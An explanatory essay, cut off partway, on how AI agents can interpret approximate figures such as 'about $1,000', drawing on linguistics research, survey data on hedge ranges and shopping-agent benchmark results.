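# How AI agents should handle approximate numbers from users

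## What an approximate number is and what an agent can do with it

An approximate number is a figure that someone gives without saying how far the true or acceptable value may be from it. "About a thousand dollars" is an approximate number, and "fifty people" is too in most conversations. Human listeners can usually handle such numbers because they share the speaker's situation and can see how the speaker reacts. AI agents are programs, most of them running on large language models, that carry out tasks for a user, such as searching, buying and booking. They have less information than a human listener, often only a line or two of text, and they sometimes have access to the user's payment card.

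Suppose one user writes "Find me a laptop for about $1,000" and another writes "I'm 90% sure my flight is on Tuesday, book the hotel." The agent has to act on inexact information in both cases. The first user's preferences determine how far from $1,000 the price can be, while the airline's record would settle the second user's flight date, regardless of what that user prefers.

### Rounding and not knowing

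A speaker may know the exact value and round it. Égré, Spector and colleagues (2020), in *On the Optimality of Vagueness*, describe a teacher who has exactly 29 students but says "around 30" because nobody in the conversation needs the exact count. In a similar case from *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack*, a speaker knows that 489 people came to a rally and blamelessly says "five hundred".

A speaker may also have no exact value to round. Égré and colleagues imagine a guest who attends a party of 77 people without counting them and is later asked how many were there. Any exact answer would be a guess, even if it happened to be right, but "around 70" is a fair report of what the guest knows.

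An agent often can't tell from a round number whether the user was simplifying or was unsure. Economists have the same difficulty when people answer survey questions in round percentages. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) repeats an earlier hypothesis that respondents round to simplify communication, to convey partial knowledge, or both. *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys* (Dovern and Glas, 2025) uses a German household survey that asked respondents why they gave round numbers. Some said they wanted to simplify and some said they were uncertain, but others said the round value was simply what they expected. A user who says "$1,000" may also mean exactly that, for example because they have a gift card for $1,000.

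The reason a number is imprecise determines what could make it precise. An agent that understood perfectly what each speaker had in mind would have the teacher's 29, but not the party's 77, because the guest never knew that number. Understanding the speaker fully would remove imprecision caused by rounding, but not imprecision caused by ignorance. *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology* (Regan, Colyvan and Burgman, 2002) draws much the same distinction between uncertainty in language and uncertainty about determinate facts.

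The laptop request could fall on either side. The user may have settled on $1,050 and rounded it, or may never have thought past "a thousand or so". In the second case, an agent can't find the user's limit by interpreting the sentence, because the user doesn't have one yet. They will discover it when they see a laptop at $1,120 with a better screen. In the hotel request, the word "Tuesday" is clear, and the only doubt is whether it is true.

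Being unsure of a number also leaves different alternatives open than approximating it does. Zaroukian (2013), in *Quantification and (Un)certainty*, points out that on Susan's birthday one can say "she's maybe thirty" but not "she's approximately thirty". Her age that day is a whole number, but "approximately" allows values such as thirty and a half. "Maybe" marks a guess, and if the guess is wrong, her age is some other whole number. The flight is a "maybe" case. If the user has the day wrong, the flight could be on Wednesday or on the Tuesday of the following week, so an agent would be wrong to treat the likelihood as spread smoothly around the stated Tuesday.

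### Wanting, believing and being sure

A speaker can use a figure to express what they want, what they believe about the world, or how strongly they believe it. In an account of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, *Intention* (Thompson, 1998) describes an old philosophical illustration of the difference between wanting and believing. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows and writes down what goes in. The shopper changes the basket if it differs from the shopping list, whereas the detective changes the written record if it differs from the basket.

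A user who asks for a laptop for "about $1,000" is stating a wish. If every decent laptop costs $1,300, the user has not made an error, and the agent has to search harder or report that the wish is hard to meet. A user who says "My flight is on Tuesday" is stating a belief. If the airline has the user on a Wednesday flight, the belief is wrong and the hotel dates should follow the airline's records. The wording of a number does not show whether it expresses a wish or a belief. "I have about $1,000 in my account" contains the same phrase as the laptop request, but it states a belief, so an agent with access to the account can check it, whereas no account records what the user would like to spend.

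The 90% is a stated confidence, the probability a person attaches to their own claim, so it belongs on neither list. It describes how sure the user is of the date, not the date itself. Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* separates expressions that change how strongly a speaker puts a claim forward, such as "I think", from expressions that change the content of the claim. On van Elswyk's account, a speaker who says "the flight is on Tuesday" without a hedge signals that they know it, and adding "I think" cancels that signal. "I'm 90% sure" also cancels it, and gives a probability. "About" changes the content by making the amount less exact, without changing how firmly the speaker asserts it. A sentence can contain both kinds of expression, as in "I think the deposit was about $200", and then the agent has to work out both how sure the user is and how exact the $200 is.

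Even the 90% may be approximate. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) observe in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that percentages look exact, but speakers often round them too, especially to multiples of five. The figure may also be poorly calibrated, since people who say 90% often aren't right nine times in ten.

### Round numbers, hedges and halos

A round number is a figure such as 50 or 1,000 that people use for nearby values as well as for the exact one. The linguist Krifka, in *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words*, starts with a road sign near Zurich airport that announces a stop sign in 103 metres. Visitors find the figure comically precise, but nobody would find 100 metres odd. Krifka's explanation is that listeners consider what the speaker could have said instead. A speaker who wanted to give only a rough idea of a number near 38 could have said "forty", which is shorter, so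 a listener who hears "thirty-eight" concludes that the speaker meant exactly that. A listener who hears "forty" can take it as exact or rough, but without other information the rough reading is the safer bet, because many more values would make it true.

Roundness depends on the scale as well as the digits. Krifka notes that people hear "twenty-four hours" as approximate and "twenty-three hours" as precise, because a day is a natural unit. Likewise, "forty-five minutes" is more approximate than "forty minutes". An agent that looks only for trailing zeros will mistake "twenty-four hours" and "forty-five minutes" for precise figures.

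A numerical hedge is a word such as "about", "around" or "almost" that loosens or shifts the number it goes with. Round numbers can be loose without a hedge, as when a person says "three o'clock" and means "three or so". Lasersohn's *Pragmatic Halos* (1999) offers an explanation that much later work builds on. Suppose someone says that Mary arrived at three o'clock, and she arrived fifteen seconds later. Lasersohn holds that the statement is strictly false, but it would be unreasonable to complain because it was close enough for practical purposes. The pragmatic halo of "three o'clock" in a given situation is the set of other times that differ from it only in ways the people in the conversation can ignore, ordered by how close they are to three. The word "exactly" trims the outer part of the halo, but some of it can remain. For example, a party guest who came at "exactly three" may have been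 a second or two late.

How people will use a statement determines the width of its halo. Lasersohn imagines attackers waiting for a town to fall asleep. For them, "the townspeople are asleep" is near enough if a few insomniacs are pottering about at home, but not if the same number are standing guard. Similarly, $1,030 is near enough to $1,000 for most laptop buyers, but even $1,001 is too much for one whose employer reimburses purchases up to $1,000 and rejects the whole claim above that. So an agent can judge the halo better by asking what would go wrong at $1,030 than by applying a fixed percentage.

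How much inaccuracy people accept in a number also depends on the setting and wording. *TABVER* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024), which presents a system for checking claims against tables, gives the example of a claim that a footballer scored a hundred goals when the record shows 101. A reader might accept this on social media, but it would be an error in a scientific article. The paper also notes that people accept "100" for 101 more readily than "101" for 100, since nobody expects 101 to be a rounded figure.

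The halo has limits as a guide for agents. It describes how much error a speaker would let pass, but the speaker might be mistaken by more than that. The party guest who said "around 70" didn't know the number, and didn't mean that 85 would be close enough. And "Tuesday" has almost no halo in a hotel booking, because a room on Monday night is no use to someone who lands on Tuesday evening.

The agent therefore needs a broader concept, the plausible range, which covers the values the user may have meant or would accept, given the words and the context. Rounding, indecision and ignorance can all widen this range, and it seldom has sharp edges. Égré and colleagues compare "between 60 and 80 people" with "around 70 people". If 87 people came, the first statement is false, but the second is not clearly false. "Around 70" also conveys that numbers close to 70 are likelier than numbers further away,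 which "between" leaves open. They discuss statements of fact, but it seems fair to apply the point to wishes too. A user who says "about $1,000" probably doesn't have strict limits of $900 and $1,100 in mind, with every price between them equally welcome. Researchers have measured how far the range usually extends, and it varies with the number and the situation.

### What the agent can do

An agent can respond to an approximate number in five ways: take it literally, read it as a range, ask the user, look the fact up, or choose a robust action, meaning one with acceptable results for every value in the plausible range. Each option suits some situations and has its own way of failing.

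Taking the figure literally is quick and sometimes correct. Krifka gives the example of a person who offers a car for one thousand euros and would not be satisfied if a buyer paid less because round numbers are approximate. For the laptop, though, a literal reading probably means a search filter set at $1,000, which hides a $1,019 machine that the user would have preferred. The user never finds out, so nobody corrects the agent. In the hotel request, an agent that reads the user literally treats Tuesday as settled. If the user's confidence is accurate, that works nine times in ten, but in the tenth case the user pays for an unused room and has no booking for the night they arrive.

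Reading the figure as a range suits the laptop request better, but the agent can get the width wrong. A range that is too narrow brings back the problem of the hidden machine, while one that is too wide leads the agent to recommend a $1,180 laptop to someone who has $1,050 to spend. Because the user wrote "find", that mistake only annoys them for a minute. If they had written "buy", they would have to return the laptop and perhaps pay a fee. A range is the wrong tool for the flight, as the birthday example suggests. An agent that books Monday to Wednesday to surround Tuesday has bought two nights the user almost certainly doesn't need, and has still done nothing about the following week.

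A clarifying question, which an agent asks before acting to find out what the user meant, clears up a misunderstanding if there is one, but it also takes the user's attention and delays the job. "How much over $1,000 would you go?" is a good question if the best laptop costs $1,090. But if the best laptop by a wide margin costs $985, no likely answer would change the recommendation, and the question wastes the user's time. The user may also not know the answer. If the user has already said they are 90% sure it's Tuesday, asking "Are you sure it's Tuesday?" tells the agent nothing new. Asking the user to open the ticket and read out the date would be more useful, but then the user has to look it up.

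For the flight, the natural response is to look the fact up, because it exists and somebody has written it down. With access to the user's email, an agent might find the booking in seconds. But it may not have permission to read the email. It may also find an old itinerary that the airline has since changed, and then it will book the wrong night with more confidence than the user ever had. In the laptop request, the agent can look up prices but not what the user wants. It could guess from past purchases or a bank balance, but that would mean going through records the user never mentioned.

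Robust action is attractive when the agent can neither ask nor check. For the hotel, it might mean booking a room with free cancellation. That often costs more than a non-refundable room, and the extra is wasted if the flight really was on Tuesday. The protection is also limited, because the user gets the money back only if someone notices the mistake before the deadline, and by then the hotel may have no room left on the right night. For the laptop, a shortlist with machines at $940, $1,010 and $1,090 would serve most of the people who might have written that sentence. Nearly all of them would also accept a single pick at $940, but many would gladly have paid more for a better machine.

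An agent can also combine these approaches. If it can't access the user's email, it can reserve a cancellable room for Tuesday while rooms are still available, tell the user when free cancellation ends, and ask them to check the ticket before then.

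## Estimating the range behind "about a thousand dollars"

Several groups of researchers have asked people what range "about" covers, and linguists have proposed ways to calculate it from the number itself. For "about 1,000", the resulting ranges vary from roughly 100 wide to wide enough to include negative prices.

### Asking people for the range

In *Natural language of uncertainty*, Ferson, O'Rawe and colleagues (2015) collected more than 800 facts, mostly from a trivia website, then changed the numbers and attached different hedges. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw two versions of a statement, such as "Roughly 25% of Canadians are Protestant" and "No more than 25% of Canadians are Protestant", and gave the lowest and highest possible value for each. After removing blanks and likely typing errors, the researchers had 6,038 ranges, covering fifteen hedges and numbers with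 no hedge.

The choice of hedge mattered much less than they had expected. "About", "around", "approximately" and "roughly" produced almost identical ranges, so an agent has no good reason to treat "roughly $1,000" as looser than "about $1,000". Workers disagreed about "nearly", with some putting the whole range on one side of the number and others putting it on both sides.

The number itself mattered more. Larger numbers got wider ranges, and so did rounder ones when the researchers held size constant. They fitted an equation that predicts the width from size and roundness, with a small adjustment for numbers ending in 5. For "about 1,000" it gives a width of about 113, which means 944 to 1,056 if the range is centred on 1,000. For "about 1,100" the width falls to about 56 because 1,100, though larger, is less round.

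When a number had no hedge, 94% of the ranges had no width. This is hard to reconcile with Krifka's view that listeners tend to hear round numbers as approximate. Katzir and Ariel also argue against that view in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*. The design may have exaggerated the effect, though, since showing workers "25%" next to "roughly 25%" hints that the plain figure is exact. And someone who reads "$1,000" as exactly $1,000 may still be happy to pay $1,019. An agent can reasonably take a missing "about" as a sign of a narrower range, but it shouldn't assume there is no range.

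The trivia statements mixed many subjects, which could have affected the widths. Lefort, Zibetti and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Dimensions for automatic interpretation of approximate numerical expressions* by not saying what their numbers measured. They asked 146 French speakers for the minimum and maximum values of 24 expressions, from "about 20" to "about 8,150". For "about 1,000", the average answers were 878 and 1,131. People who used mathematics regularly gave about the same ranges as people who didn't.

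Most of the ranges were symmetric, but the share varied from 90% for "about 1,500" to 51% for "about 4,730". The average range for "about 4,730" ran from 4,632 to 4,794, which is 98 below the number and 64 above it. Lefort and colleagues suggest that people tend to choose convenient endpoints such as 4,700 and 4,750, which needn't be equally far from the number. This hardly affects symmetry at 1,000, because there are equally convenient numbers on both sides.

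A fixed percentage is risky because the margin people allowed varied with the number. On average, they allowed about 20% either way for "about 20", 12 or 13% for "about 1,000", and 6 or 7% for "about 8,000".

Unlike those two studies, *ComboShoppingBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) asked about purchases. It is a test for shopping agents, so it needed a rule for which totals count as "around" the amount a customer names. To set one, the researchers showed 35 people shopping requests with target amounts and asked for the lowest and highest final payments that would still be "about" that amount. The median lowest payment was 17% below the target, and the median highest was 13% above it. Applied to $1,000, that gives a range of $830 to $1,130.

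Li and colleagues then simplified this to 15% on each side, with a minimum of 5 yuan, since 15% of a 20-yuan lunch would be only 3 yuan. They also rounded the ends outwards, so in their worked example "around 300" covers 250 to 350. A symmetric band is convenient for scoring, but it raises the upper limit, and respondents had allowed less room above the target than below it. At $1,000, the upper limit rises from $1,130 to $1,150. The percentages may also not apply to a laptop, because half of the test's product-only tasks had targets of 300 yuan or less, and the French averages suggest that percentage tolerance shrinks as numbers get larger.

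### Calculating the range from the digits

A designer without survey data could try to estimate the range from the number alone. Linguists have a well-known rule for this, which grew out of Krifka's work on round numbers and treats numbers as marks on a ruler. A ruler marked in hundreds has 300, 400 and 500, and a finer one marked in tens has 390, 400 and 410. The number 400 appears on both, but 430 appears only on the finer one.

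Sauerland and Stateva, in *Scalar vs. Epistemic Vagueness*, propose that words such as "about" and "approximately" call for the coarsest scale available. The range then extends half a step of that scale on each side of the stated number. Lefort and colleagues set out a version, also drawing on the linguist Stephanie Solt, in which the steps are powers of ten. "About 400" therefore means 350 to 450, while "about 430" means 425 to 435.

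This explains why "about 430" sounds tighter than "about 400". But 1,000 is also a mark on the scale of thousands, and on that scale the rule gives "about $1,000" a range of $500 to $1,500. Krifka treats a distance of "one thousand kilometers" as accurate to within 50 km, which assumes steps of a hundred and would give 950 to 1,050. Sauerland and Stateva leave it to the context to determine which scales apply. Somebody has to choose the scale before the rule can produce a range, and most of the difficulty with $1,000 is in making that choice.

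Applying powers of ten mechanically also creates jumps that are unlikely to match what shoppers mean. "About $900" would mean $850 to $950, but the range for "about $1,000" would be ten times as wide. "About 100" and "about 800" would both get a range 100 wide, although the average ranges in the French survey were 27 and 125 wide. When Lefort and colleagues compared three models against their data, the scale-based model fitted worst.

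In *How much is “about”?* (2016), Lefort, Lesot and colleagues had already tried to predict the median answers from the same survey. The scale-based rule came close to the median endpoint 28% of the time. An equation of the kind Ferson's group used was that close only 20% of the time, though its misses were less serious. The paper's own model came close 58% of the time. It assumes that people look for endpoints that are close to the number and simple to say, so "about 440" becomes 430 to 450.

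Ferson and colleagues also describe a cruder digit rule, but only as an example of a system of fixed definitions. They chose to measure ordinary usage instead. Under the rule, "about" means plus or minus two units in the place of the last significant digit, so "about 7" means 5 to 9. The only significant digit in 1,000 is the 1, which is in the thousands place, so "about $1,000" would mean anything from minus $1,000 to $3,000. The same system makes "around" five times as loose as "about", whereas the workers in their survey treated the two words almost identically.

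### Leaving the width open

Égré and colleagues object to giving "around" any fixed range, including the scale-based one, because the word has no sharp boundaries. Even if everyone is counting in tens, so that the scale-based range for "around 20 people" stops at 25, the phrase isn't necessarily false when 26 came.

On their account, "around 40" means "within some distance y of 40", and the speaker doesn't say what y is, so the listener has to consider every distance the speaker might have meant. 40 falls inside every resulting range, 41 falls inside all but the narrowest, and 75 falls inside only the very wide ones. Numbers near 40 are therefore more likely than numbers far from it, with no sharp boundary between them.

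The calculation uses what the listener believed beforehand about the quantity and about y. After hearing "around n", the probability of a particular number k is proportional to

(prior probability of k) × (probability that y is at least |n − k|)

where |n − k| is the distance between k and n.

The simplest case is a listener who knows almost nothing and considers every number from 0 to 2n equally likely, and every y from 0 to n equally likely too. A number k is then inside the range for each y from |n − k| up to n, which is n − |n − k| + 1 different distances. Adding up these counts for all the possible numbers gives (n + 1)², so

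P(k) = (n − |n − k| + 1) / (n + 1)²

For "around 40", the denominator is 41², or 1,681. The number 40 has a probability of 41/1,681, or about 2.4%, and 34 and 46 each have a probability of 35/1,681, or about 2.1%. The thirteen numbers from 34 to 46, which lie within 15% of 40, have a combined probability of 491/1,681, or only about 29%. A range would have to run from 28 to 52 to hold half of the probability, and from 12 to 68 to hold 90%.

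People report much narrower ranges. In the French survey, the average range for "about 40" was 34 to 45. Égré and colleagues discuss the same mismatch with Ferson's data, and suggest that people leave out values with negligible probability. That could explain why nobody mentions 2 or 78, but not why the average range starts at 34, because in this calculation 33 is still 83% as likely as 40. The mismatch probably comes from assuming that every y is equally likely.

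A better assumption about y narrows the range considerably. Égré and colleagues note that "around 40" may bring the interval from 30 to 50 to mind, and that the listener could give more weight to distances that stay inside it. If y can be anything from 0 to 10, the share of probability between 34 and 46 rises from 29% to 83%. The words are the same in both calculations, so most of the narrowing comes from what the listener already knew. An agent needs a source for that knowledge, such as surveys that show which distances people usually have in mind.

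The account also explains why "around" can convey more than "between". *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) gives an example in which attendance comes in multiples of ten. The speaker is sure the number wasn't 0 or 80, and assigns a 64% chance to 40, 16% each to 30 and 50, and 1% each to 10, 20, 60 and 70. The narrowest "between" statement that covers every number the speaker considers possible is "between 10 and 70". A listener who hears it would give each of the seven numbers about a 14% chance and couldn't tell that the speaker favours 40.

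A listener who hears "around 40" assigns a probability of 20% to 40, 16% each to 30 and 50, and less to numbers further out. The listener also assigns 4% each to 0 and 80, which the speaker had excluded, but still ends up closer to what the speaker believes than after hearing "between 10 and 70". Égré and Spector measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. It is 0.65 for "around 40" and 0.89 for "between 10 and 70".

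For the same reason, an agent that filters a search for "about $1,000" should also rank the results partly by their distance from $1,000. If the user rounded the number, though, the most likely price may be slightly above or below $1,000. In their model, Égré and colleagues also assume that speaker and listener start with the same expectations, which they admit is usually untrue. For example, an agent that has just read two hundred laptop listings has different expectations from a user who last bought a laptop six years ago.

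### The methods compared

The table applies each method to "about 1,000".

| Method | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Digit rule sketched by Ferson and colleagues | −1,000 to 3,000 | Place of the last significant digit |
| Scale-based rule, steps of 1,000 | 500 to 1,500 | Coarsest power of ten |
| Scale-based rule, steps of 100 | 950 to 1,050 | Krifka's reading of "one thousand kilometers" |
| Formula from Égré and colleagues, no prior knowledge | 707 to 1,293 | Central range with half the probability |
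| Average endpoints from Lefort and colleagues | 878 to 1,131 | 146 French speakers, no context |
| Equation from Ferson and colleagues | 944 to 1,056 | Trivia statements, range centred on 1,000 |
| Median endpoints from Li and colleagues | 830 to 1,130 | 35 people reading shopping requests |

The digit rule and the thousand-step version of the scale-based rule both go wrong because they use only the position of the last non-zero digit, which in 1,000 is also the first digit. A shopper who writes "about $1,000" has almost certainly thought about the difference between $700 and $1,000, even though the zeros don't show it. The formula with no prior knowledge gives a wide range because it treats a $200 laptop and a $1,800 laptop as equally plausible before the user says anything.

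The two general surveys agree better than they appear to in the table. The equation from Ferson and colleagues predicts the logarithm of the width, so its 113 is roughly a median. Lefort and colleagues averaged the endpoints directly, so a few very wide ranges can widen their result. If individual widths vary around the equation's prediction as Ferson's group assumed, the average width for "about 1,000" is roughly 280, close to the French average of 253. Many people therefore have a narrower range in mind than these averages.

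For a shopping agent, the medians from Li and colleagues are the most sensible starting point, because they come from people who were thinking about a purchase. But the sample was only 35 people, and they were judging whether the word "about" still fitted, which is easier than deciding whether to spend another $130.

### What context adds

In 1977, the linguist Jerrold Sadock concluded that approximate expressions depend too much on context to be reduced to rules. Ferson and colleagues list some of his examples. "About a dozen" is looser than "about 12", and "about two and a half" is looser than "about 2.5", although the quantities are equal. A "six-foot insect" is also less exact than a "six-foot man".

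The survey data support part of this. The equation from Ferson and colleagues accounts for 74% of the variation in the widths for "about", measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure is high partly because the numbers in the statements varied enormously in size, and ranges for millions are wider than ranges for tens. The remaining variation is large. For "about 1,000", the equation implies that roughly two-thirds of individual widths lie between 29 and 432.

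However, the researchers found no significant effect when they sorted the units into seven groups such as money, length and time. Whether the items were countable made a difference for only two of the sixteen wordings. These results count against the idea that every kind of quantity needs its own rule, but they don't explain the example of the insect and the man. Both lengths are in feet, so comparing unit groups can't detect that people expect a man's height to be accurate to an inch or so and have no such expectation about insects.

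Sadock's objection therefore defeats any rule meant to give the final answer. The agent can still use a range from survey data as a first guess and correct it with whatever it knows about the case. Banks that handle letters of credit do fix "about" at 10% either way, but they agreed on that in advance, and laptop buyers have no such agreement.

Known prices are often the most useful correction. If the suitable laptops cost $949, $1,049 and $1,399, the agent doesn't need to know whether the range ends at $1,110 or $1,150. When the number describes a fact, a list of candidates can nearly determine which one the user means. Suppose a user says that a deposit was "around $200", and only two payments could match, one of $180 and one of $350. Even if the agent assumes nothing about the width of the range, the formula makes $180 about 78% likely. If the agent also knows that people rarely say "around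 $200" for amounts more than $100 away, the $180 payment is the only plausible match.

It may also be unclear whether the user meant the listed price or the total. Li and colleagues apply the range to the final payment, after coupons and delivery fees. A laptop listed at $1,060 is well inside the shoppers' range, but with 8% sales tax it costs about $1,145, which is outside it.

The user's history can show how far from a stated price they will go. Someone who asked for a chair at "about $200" and bought one for $235 probably has a wider range than someone who rejected everything over $205. One purchase is weak evidence, though, because the buyer may have found nothing cheaper. Lefort and colleagues suggest that "about 10,000 euros" may also mean different things from a buyer and from a seller, but they didn't test this.

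As with "twenty-four hours", a number can be round because of its unit even if its digits don't look round. An agent that converts "about 100 yards" to 91 metres before estimating the range loses the clue that the number was round, so it should keep the user's original words.

Countable items come in whole numbers, and shops often sell them in packs. A 15% band around "about three tickets" contains only the number three, so the percentage isn't useful there. For "about 40 bread rolls" in packs of twelve, the choice is between 36 and 48. Whether something is countable can also help explain why a number is inexact. Égré and colleagues point out that a teacher who knew the exact number would hardly say "around 18 children", because 18 isn't a round number of children. The phrase suggests that the speaker isn't sure. "Around 18 kilometres", by contrast, could easily be 18.2 rounded.

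### Why the median can misjudge one user

Even with good context, an agent that relies on survey results is guessing about one person from the answers of many. The 13% from Li and colleagues is a median, so about half of the respondents put their upper end at 13% or less. That makes it a poor safety margin. If an agent recommends a laptop at $1,130 because the median range allows it, the price would be outside "about $1,000" for roughly half of such people. The median low end and the median high end may also come from different respondents, so the range they form may not be one that anyone gave.

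Individual answers vary widely. Lefort and colleagues found an average of about fifteen different answers for each endpoint in their survey. For "about 500", typical ranges included 499 to 501, 490 to 510 and 450 to 550. The widest of these is fifty times as wide as the narrowest, so no single range could suit everyone surveyed.

Lefort and colleagues use a curve, rather than a single range, to show what share of people would count each value as "about" a given number. If half of them count 95 as "about 100", then 95 gets a score of 0.5. An agent could use such a curve to see that a laptop at $1,020 would suit nearly everyone who says "about $1,000", while one at $1,130 would suit only about half. The curve wouldn't show which half the user belongs to, so suggesting the $1,130 laptop would be risky. The user's reaction to the first few suggestions can then be more informative than another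 survey. If they turn down a good machine at $1,060 because of the price, the agent should lower the top of its range for that user, regardless of what the median shopper would accept.

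## Telling a limit from a target

An agent has to work out what a user's number is for, because surveys can show which prices people would still call "about $1,000" but not which of those prices a particular user would want. Laptops at $850 and $1,120 both fall inside the shoppers' range from Li and colleagues. A user with $1,000 in the bank wants to hear about the $850 laptop, while a user who edits video and mentioned $1,000 to indicate how good a machine they need may prefer the one at $1,120.

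When a user asks for a laptop at "about" a certain price, the price may be a limit that they don't want to exceed by much. It may also be a target that they want the result to be close to, whether above or below. Or the user may be guessing what laptops cost, in which case the number is little evidence of what they are willing to spend.

### Cues and mistakes

A price limit rules out anything above it but doesn't show how much the user wants to spend. The user might want the best laptop within the limit, or a cheaper one that does the job. An agent that mistakes a limit for a target may skip a good $700 laptop, or add accessories to bring the total up to $1,000. It may also treat $1,100 as no worse than $900, and the user's card could be declined.

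When a number is a target, spending much less can be a failure. If four siblings agree to spend about $1,000 each on their parents' anniversary, one who spends $600 lets the others down, even if the gift was a bargain. An agent that mistakes the target for a limit will look for such a bargain and report the savings as a success.

When a user guesses at a price, the agent should go by the real price instead. Someone who writes "I need the same laptop again, they're about $1,000" wants to pay $780 if that is what it now costs. If it costs $1,350, they may still buy it, but they would want to know first. An agent that treats the guess as a limit might substitute a weaker model, and one that treats it as a target might look for a more expensive version of a laptop the user could have had for $780. An agent that makes the opposite mistake and treats a real limit as a guess might buy a $1,350 laptop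 for a user who has only $1,000.

| Cue | Suggests a limit | Suggests a target | Suggests a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I can go to about $1,000" | "Something in the $1,000 range" | "I think they cost about $1,000" |
| Purpose | Staying within savings | Matching other people's gifts | Replacing a particular model |
| Who pays | An employer with a spending cap | A group that has already collected the money | An insurer that refunds the actual price |
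| Fees | "Including tax and delivery" | "The gift itself should be about $1,000" | "About $1,000 plus tax", as in an advertisement |

These cues are common sense, and any of them can mislead. An employee with a $1,000 equipment allowance has a strict limit, but they lose whatever they don't spend, so they probably also treat $1,000 as a target and want a machine that costs close to it. The cue in the fees row is even weaker, because many people forget about tax until they reach the checkout.

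The word "about" is slight evidence against a strict limit. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on an experiment by Solt and colleagues on how listeners judge people who give precise or approximate numbers. Approximating hurts a speaker's image more when the situation calls for precision, so people have some reason to avoid "about" when going even a dollar over would cause trouble. But a user typing a quick request to software may not care how they come across, so an agent shouldn't rely on this evidence.

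### How shopping agents read "around"

ComboShoppingBench, the shopping test from Li and colleagues, shows what agents do when the wording is ambiguous. In each of its 291 tasks, the agent has to put together a basket of items that go together, such as a phone with accessories that fit it or a dinner for a group. Each task comes with five or six coupons, and a program checks the final payment against the budget.

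The budget is a limit in 100 tasks, "around" an amount in 88, and a range with both ends stated in 103. Li and colleagues assigned the wording with a random-looking but repeatable calculation, so they didn't reserve "around" for the harder tasks. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 22 configurations.

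| Budget wording | Outputs that met the budget |
|---|---|
| Limit | 85% |
| "Around" an amount | 49% |
| Explicit range | 87% |

The explicit ranges are the most useful comparison because Li and colleagues calculated them in the same way as the hidden ranges behind "around". For the same basket, one user would say "between 250 and 350 yuan" and another "around 300", and the program would accept the same totals from both. Agents could evidently keep the total within a range of that width when the user stated both ends, so most of the gap between 87% and 49% must come from how they treated the word "around".

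When agents missed the range in the "around" tasks, they usually spent too little. 36% of outputs fell below the range, and at most 15% went above it. Li and colleagues conclude that agents often treat "around N" as an upper limit. All the agents did worse with "around" than with the other two wordings.

The coupons may have contributed to the underspending. Every request asked the agent to make the best use of them, which could encourage it to save money in general. Li and colleagues intended the agent to choose a basket within the range first and then pay as little as possible for it. The coupons can't explain the whole gap, because requests with explicit ranges included the same instruction and agents rarely missed those ranges. But they could still have led agents to underspend in tasks where the user gave no lower figure, and agents might underspend less in a shop without coupons.

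Extended reasoning raised the average share of outputs that met the budget from about 71% to 78% across all three wordings, but it did not help every model. GPT-5.5 improved from 62% to 86%, while Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, fell from 75% to 63%. Because these figures combine the wordings, they don't show whether reasoning made the models better at interpreting "around" or just better at arithmetic.

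### Is a cheaper basket a mistake?

Many users who say "around 300 yuan" would be pleased to get everything they asked for at 230. The test's wording also supports reading the number as a limit, since it says "the budget is around N" and people commonly use "budget" for the most they can spend. If the number is a limit, some of the 36% were good answers that the test marked as failures.

Li and colleagues reply that "around N" means a level of spending, and that a much cheaper basket implies a different class of product, a smaller quantity or a less complete set. The lowest payments that people named in their questionnaire partly support this. But those people were judging only whether "about" still fitted, and someone can agree that 230 isn't "about 300" and still be delighted to pay it.

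The case for treating a price as a target is strongest when the agent can learn something from it that the rest of the request leaves out. "Dinner for four, around 300 yuan" doesn't mention portion sizes or the quality of the restaurant, so the 300 is the only clue to either. A 150-yuan dinner may feed four people but be smaller or plainer than the user wanted. The case is weaker when the user has specified the goods. If they want a particular charger, a two-metre cable and a case for a named phone, they lose little or nothing when the agent finds exactly those items for less.

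The test checks separately whether the basket satisfies the rest of the request, so a basket can contain everything the user listed and still fail on price. The 36% therefore includes both real bargains and skimpy dinners, in unknown proportions. It is good evidence that agents tend to read "around" as a limit, but weaker evidence that they disappointed users.

An agent can avoid much of the problem by explaining what the user would give up by choosing the cheaper option. If it says "This one is $720 and has half the storage of the $990 model," the user can quickly decide between them. If the agent shows only the $720 laptop, a user who meant $1,000 as a target may assume that nothing better was available near that price.

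### Keeping to a limit once it is known

An agent that has correctly identified a limit still has to apply it, even when it conflicts with the user's other wishes. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users, programs that play the user and reveal their requirements over several turns. In 97 of the scenarios, a hard rule conflicted with a softer preference, and the model had to follow the rule. Nine models passed 57% of these scenarios on average, ranging from 48% to 73%.

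The same models passed 87% to 96% of the scenarios that mainly required them to keep track of changing details, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main problem. They seem to have more trouble deciding which requirement takes priority. The scenarios also cover subjects such as travel and healthcare, and Chen and colleagues designed them as a stress test, so models should succeed on more than 57% of ordinary shopping requests.

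Some of the difficulty comes from the conversation itself. When the researchers took scenarios that a model consistently failed and put all the facts into a single message, the model often passed. An agent could therefore restate the limit and the preferences together just before it chooses a product. However, when Chen and colleagues showed models summaries of the conversation so far, the average across models hardly changed, though one model gained about seven percentage points.

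### Reasoning about why someone said the number

To tell whether a number is a limit, a target or a guess, an agent has to infer the speaker's purpose from the words. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model of a listener who does this. The paper covers reports of what people had paid, rather than requests, but the method applies to requests too.

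In the main experiment, 120 participants read short scenes in which someone has bought an electric kettle, a watch or a laptop. A friend asks whether it was expensive, and the buyer answers with a price, such as "It cost 1,000 dollars." Participants then rated how likely the item was to have cost each of ten amounts. Five were round, from $50 to $10,000, and the other five were a dollar or so away from those.

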